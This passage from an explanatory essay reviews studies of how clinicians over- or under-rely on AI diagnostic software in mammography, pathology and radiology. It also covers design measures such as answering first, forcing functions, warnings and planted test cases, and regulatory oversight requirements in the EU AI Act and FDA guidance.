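Cutting the AI's error rate from the laboratory's 30% to 5% reduces the loss from about 76 to about 13. If rarer errors made readers twice as likely to follow them, the loss would be 25. Even if every reader followed every error, it would be 35, less than half the loss at 30%. Lower vigilance could therefore cancel much, but not all, of the benefit of a more accurate AI.

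In clinics, the share of doctors who follow the AI's wrong answers is unknown. A hospital can estimate the AI's error rate by following up patients, and can test how well its doctors read the images the AI got wrong when they work without it. But it rarely records a doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's answer, so it can't tell which wrong diagnoses the AI caused.

A single error rate also combines very different mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next 39 months and cleared 94.3% of the healthy women. The paper's figures imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, so for every 1,000 women the software would miss about 8 cancers and raise about 56 false alarms. If the same 70% and 36% apply,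 following these errors would lead to 2 missed cancers and 14 needless recalls. The estimate of 2 missed cancers is probably too high, because some of those cancers would not have been visible at the time, even to doctors working without AI.

### A pathology trial in which the AI was rarely wrong

The losses were smaller than the formula would predict in a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model for diagnosing lung disease from microscope slides. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart. They chose at random who would start with AI, to protect the comparison from practice effects, and used the model's real mistakes instead of planting any.

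Pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. In 477 of the 5,264 assisted readings (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. In 32 (0.6%), the reverse happened. Only 12 of those 32 involved a pathologist adopting the AI's error, a loss of 2.3 right answers per 1,000 readings, compared with about 6 from the formula at this model's error rate.

This was not because pathologists were good at rejecting the model's errors. The model was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Under the traditional view, all 93 would be overreliance, while under the appropriateness view, only the 12 in which the pathologist had been right without AI would be.

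Working alone, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings, counting the 12 right answers they gave up and all 27 readings that did not end in the AI's error. They therefore gave up at least 31% of their right answers, close to the 36% in the estimate, even though the model made far fewer errors than the AI in the mammography experiment. They lost few right answers overall, mainly because the model was seldom wrong and they usually struggled with the same cases.

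The result may not apply to tasks on which the model is less accurate, such as predicting whether cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, which the trial did not include. In a separate test on consecutive patients, the model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and the pathologists' diagnoses did not affect anyone's treatment.

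### Screening real patients

The strongest evidence about real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram.

Conti and colleagues described early results from the first 80,033 women, and Sánchez notes that the difference in cancers found could still have been due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI.

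Radiologists could find more cancers overall with AI and still miss some because they relied on it too much. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

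The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show only that AI was not more than 20% worse, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them as saying that the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure.

These results still put an upper limit on the harm overreliance could have done. Even if every interval cancer in the AI group had happened because a radiologist trusted a reassuring score, that would be only 1.55 cases per 1,000 women. Most of these cases probably had other causes, since the group without AI had at least as many. The limit doesn't count missed cancers that the next screening round catches. The trial also can't show how radiologists respond to a wrong score, because it compared two whole ways of organising screening.

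An American study had similarly encouraging results but a weaker design. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI, up from 3.76. They recalled 10.4% of women, up from 9.06%, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. The study's 35 breast specialists showed no significant change in cancers found or in the share of recalls that were cancer. The study's lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

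The study compared mammograms from before and after the software arrived, so other changes over time could have affected the results. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a company abstract that appears to describe the same study, reports that the radiologists had previously used an older kind of detection software, so the comparison was between AI and that software rather than between AI and no computer help.

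In the new workflow, a breast specialist also reviewed the mammogram if the AI flagged it as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman. This protects against underreliance, but not against cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The study had no data on missed or interval cancers, so it can't show whether the software caused omission errors.

Pesapane argues that the human reader explains why this study and the British eye-tracking experiment had opposite results. A simpler explanation is that McCabe and colleagues, like the Dutch eye-tracking researchers, averaged over all the mammograms and did not look separately at the AI's mistakes.

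### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Overreliance may not be more common than underreliance. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions were real AI output, shown as a probability for each condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

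They then estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own view. In odds form, the model that fitted best is approximately:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI multiplier)^0.26

The AI multiplier is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Someone who gave full weight to both sources would have an exponent of 1 for each. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction has a multiplier of 8. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 2, a 67% chance. With the estimated exponents, they rise to only about 0.5, a 34% chance.

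The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. If the prediction is based on a round grey spot that the radiologist has already considered, it may add nothing. If it adds nothing, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 20%, but the same formula still raises it to 34%. So a radiologist can give AI too little weight in general and still give it too much on a particular film.

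This explains why the average effect was close to zero. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people also gave AI advice too little weight.

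These findings don't contradict the mammography experiments. A bare probability may be less persuasive than a mark on the image or a specific BI-RADS category. An average weight is also a poor guide to what happens in the few cases where the AI is badly wrong.

### What happens after years of use

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied records of 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. An American hospital system took the scans before and after it introduced software that flags suspected clots. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the flags in the first year and about 12% by the second.

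Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them carefully. They also suggest that fear of liability for a missed clot may have played a part. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but survival also depends on many things besides a radiologist's reading.

The rate of diagnosis also gives some evidence that radiologists had not simply begun to accept false alarms. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting an extra 18% of flags would add about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. The researchers saw no such rise, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a change of that size could have gone unnoticed.

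Some radiologists rejected half the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, and large differences remained after five years. Without knowing which flags were wrong, nobody can say which group relied on the software appropriately.

### Whether overreliance explains the failure of older software

Computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms before modern AI, is the main precedent for a tool that helped less than expected. Large American studies did not find the expected benefit, which Pesapane attributes to how clinics evaluated and introduced the software and how radiologists used it when reading mammograms.

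Overreliance could have cancelled a real benefit. In the older study that Bernstein and colleagues cite, the share of software-missed cancers that readers found was 25 percentage points lower with the software than without it. If software misses a fifth of all cancers, that drop lowers the overall share found by 5 points. Readers would have to find about 6 points more of the other four-fifths just to make up for that loss.

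But ignoring correct marks would also produce a disappointing average. Radiologists might have learned to ignore the software's marks if it put false ones on many normal mammograms. Or the software may mostly have marked cancers that they would have found anyway. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had similar marks available and still missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the software had marked the missed cancers. Radiologists who relied on it too much would miss more of the cancers it left unmarked, while radiologists who ignored it would dismiss cancers it had correctly marked. An average across hundreds of thousands of women can't distinguish the two, so the failure is not good evidence of overreliance, though overreliance may have contributed to it.

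## What gets users to check

People follow fewer wrong AI answers when they must give their own answer first or wait before seeing the AI's. They often follow fewer right answers too, so their overall accuracy may hardly change. Warnings to distrust the AI have had mixed results. Feedback and planted test images look promising, but the evidence for them is indirect.

### Reading the image first

A radiologist who has already decided that a spot is a nipple shadow has a reason to question software that calls it a nodule. One who sees the label "nodule" first may look only for features that fit it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* reports that many approved products have the radiologist read the images without AI, then review them with the AI's results. In other arrangements, the radiologist sees the AI's results from the start or reviews only what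 the AI has picked out.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI model's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from a real model. The model gave a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle marked those with at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

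The radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 71% of the findings it had marked, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With so few participants, that gap is weak evidence by itself. What happened on either side of the 60% cutoff is more revealing:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported by those who saw the AI at once | Reported by those who answered first |
|---|---|---|
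| 55% to 59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, red triangle | 48% | 40% |

A confidence of 61% is hardly better evidence than 59%, so the triangle itself probably caused much of the jump. The jump was 28 points for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 15 points for those who gave their own answer first.

Answering first did not clearly improve accuracy. On the findings that radiologists are most likely to agree about, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences could be due to chance. If they are accurate, answering first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

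Answering before seeing the AI's answer took less extra time than the researchers had expected. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and they changed only about 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they probably kept many wrong answers.

Later experiments differ in how much people benefited from making their own judgment before seeing advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate when they received advice after an initial diagnosis, and least accurate without advice. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw it from the start. The physicians were working from clinical information in general, so this is only indirect evidence about images.

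*The Devil's Advocate* had 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnose swallowing disorders from video. Giving their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's helped on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy on hard ones. The paper attributes this to senior doctors feeling that an AI is challenging their expertise when it contradicts a diagnosis they have already given. Part of the reason may also be that first answers are wrong more often on hard cases, so sticking to them causes more errors.

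Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't always protect users from bad advice, because those who disagree with the AI may not know which answer is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from patients' faces, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer. Wrong AI answers led some of them to give a wrong second answer. The paper suggests that these participants may not have known the diseases well enough to defend a correct first choice. Someone who guessed correctly has little reason to keep that answer when the AI seems confident in a different one.

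### Keeping the two answers apart

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the person reading the image. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing sets of cases. Five were visual, covering skin lesions, colonoscopies and deepfakes, and the rest included beer reviews and predictions of rearrest. The tie-break was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but it let more of the AI's errors through:

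| When the person and the AI first disagreed | Right in the end with AI advice | Right in the end with a tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. The second person had no first answer to stick to. However, people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so the second person often agreed with its wrong answer without having seen it. For example, a second radiologist may also mistake a nipple shadow for a nodule. The tie-break did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

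These results come from recombining answers that people had already given, and nobody ran the procedure with real disagreements. It would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Breast screening gives some idea of the extra work this could involve. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. About as many cancers were found as before, but 38% more cases needed further discussion.

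In that paper's own experiment, radiologists reviewed a first opinion from either a colleague or an AI, and overturned wrong opinions more readily when they came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the radiologists' greater scepticism did not make up for them.

### Having to ask or wait

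Designers can also make the AI's answer a little harder to get. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions, interruptions that push people to think as they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

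Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation of the proposed replacements. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The effects of these three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
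| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did far better on the same photographs, so the obstacles undid less than half of the harm.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people with an obstacle were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its answer at once. The obstacles made people follow the AI less often whether it was right or wrong.

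Participants rated the systems with obstacles as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. A hospital that chose software by popularity would probably still pick the version without obstacles, just as the doctors in the chest X-ray experiment preferred text.

The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its best replacement right 11% of the time with an obstacle, compared with 2% without one. For the others, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test without images in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people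 judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Waiting is a bigger burden in a clinic than in a short online task. A 30-second wait per image adds 50 minutes to a list of 100, unless the radiologist uses the wait to read the image. A radiologist who answers messages instead loses the time without getting the benefit.

### Telling users to be suspicious

A warning takes almost no effort to add. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning in four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to learn, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task first alone and then with advice from a pretend AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then recovered.

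Before the advice began, the researchers told one group to use the AI but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They told the other group that the AI was very good, though it might make some errors.

| | Told to be cautious | Told the AI was very good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The instruction made almost no difference to how often people accepted either kind of advice. Peters and Scharlau also measured how well people told two categories apart, using d′, on which guessing scores 0. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the cautious group and by 0.89 in the other, so the instruction seems to have done slight harm, if anything. The cautious group gained less from right advice, and wrong advice did not clearly harm them less. Only one of the four experiments favoured the instruction.

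Participants noticed when the advice got much worse, and said they trusted it less. But lower trust did not make them any better at using the advice. Once the advice recovered, they performed just as they had before it declined.

Other research suggests that warnings can work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified mock tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. People given a more general warning also copied the AI's bias less when they later worked alone. But people who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

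The results may differ because the tasks did. Anyone could see which colour was more common in the tissue samples, and the AI always erred in the same direction. Peters and Scharlau's participants were much less able to judge for themselves. Working alone, they scored 0.95 on average, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy for someone with no preference for either answer. In the earlier inequality, a warning raises q, the user's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Users then look harder, but this helps only if d, the chance that a look reveals the error, is high.

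Timing may matter too. Participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiments read the instruction once, at the start. The researchers cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance among students using a language model.

### Learning the right answer afterwards

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether they or the AI was right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had 132 people classify noisy photographs with advice from a classifier. After each answer, the correct category lit up while the advice stayed on the screen, so participants could see both their own mistakes and the classifier's.

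The researchers compared participants' results with the best possible result from combining a person's answers with the classifier's. This best result counts a photograph as right if either the person or the classifier would have been right alone, so reaching it would require always knowing which one to believe. Participants came close with all three classifiers.

Feedback may not be the only cause. The objects were also familiar, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that having to rate their own confidence may have made participants think. Every participant received feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the others. The finding of no automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared participants with a hypothetical person who accepts every answer. Someone who accepted most of the classifier's mistakes could still do better than that.

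The feedback radiologists get is selective as well as slow, because further tests soon reveal a false alarm but not a dismissed cancer. Radiologists could therefore learn that the software's marks are usually false alarms, but learn little about the cancers it leaves unmarked. Those cancers are also rare. At the earlier estimate of one in 1,250 mammograms, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would encounter about four.

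Even quick feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, in a task where they saw what happened to patients with and without a treatment. Judging a treatment's effect is harder than recognizing a bear in a photograph, since some patients recover without treatment. Judging whether a spot was cancer falls somewhere between the two in difficulty.

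### Planting test images

Airport security uses software to deal with rare targets and missing feedback. The software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener whether they caught the weapon. Screeners see more targets, and their employer learns how many they miss.

Evans and colleagues showed that something similar is possible in radiology by adding mammograms to a hospital's normal workload. A hospital could test reliance on AI by planting old cases that its own software had got wrong, along with the software's original output. The share of errors that readers caught would be the figure missing from the earlier estimate of harm in clinics.

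Planted errors could also motivate people to check. They make errors seem more common, which raises the user's estimate of q. They also give the reader a personal stake, because missing a planted error goes on their record, whereas the detective who skips a phone call may never suffer for it. But none of the experiments on AI advice described so far tested whether planted errors make people check more in ordinary work.

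An obvious error, such as calling a nipple shadow a broken rib, would be too easy to catch and would make readers look better at checking than they are. A test made up only of wrong answers would reward readers who reject everything, so the hospital would need to include right answers as well. It would also have to remove each test case from the records before anyone acted on it.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a radiologist catches. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. At one planted error per 100 ordinary cases, even a 20-error test would take 2,000 cases.

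### Making it easy to disagree

Users who find an error may still let it through if correcting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and the AI's figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one.

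The material was visual only in that people had to look at a table. They read numbers and applied rules, which is quite different from recognising what a photograph or scan shows.

Participants who had to enter the right figure corrected less often, accepting more wrong figures but also rejecting fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, but no less accurate overall. That would still be harmful in a task where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

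Correction effort adds another term to the inequality for when a check pays. If correcting an error costs r, the user pays it only when a check finds one, so checking pays when

q × d × (L − r) > c

In the earlier example, a check had an expected benefit of 5 and a cost of 4. If each correction costs 60, the expected benefit falls to 0.05 × 0.5 × (200 − 60) = 3.5, and the user is better off not checking.

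This suggests that rejecting an AI's answer should be as easy as accepting it. Letting radiologists accept a mark with one click but requiring a written reason to dismiss it would push them toward false alarms. Requiring a reason only when they add a finding would push them toward omissions.

Beck and colleagues also varied the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of misread digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. A bonus or an easy correction button can't help much when people don't recognise the error.

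People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. A survey had measured their views a week earlier, so this doesn't contradict Peters and Scharlau. A lasting attitude may affect how people work in ways that a one-sentence instruction does not.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to catch the errors of high-risk AI. Its duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something the design should help overseers remain aware of.

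Awareness is a weak safeguard if it comes only from a warning like the one Peters and Scharlau tested. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not explicitly require testing whether they catch them. Vicente and Matute argue more broadly that current laws do not define adequate supervision or the skills supervisors need. Technical standards could still provide these requirements and definitions.

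Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A second check helps guard against carelessness, but two people who compare the same pair of faces may both accept a good lookalike. The rule does not require either of them to look for other evidence, such as a work record. The Kentucky ruling comes closer to requiring that, but only for arrests.

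The US Food and Drug Administration puts more weight on experiments. Its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious findings in radiology images recommends reader studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. Such studies provide better evidence than a description of how oversight should work because they measure how clinicians perform.

A comparison of overall performance can still hide a failure to catch errors, as it would have for the pathologists who used the lung model. To check whether clinicians catch the software's errors, a regulator would need separate results for the cases the software got wrong, showing how clinicians answered them with and without it.
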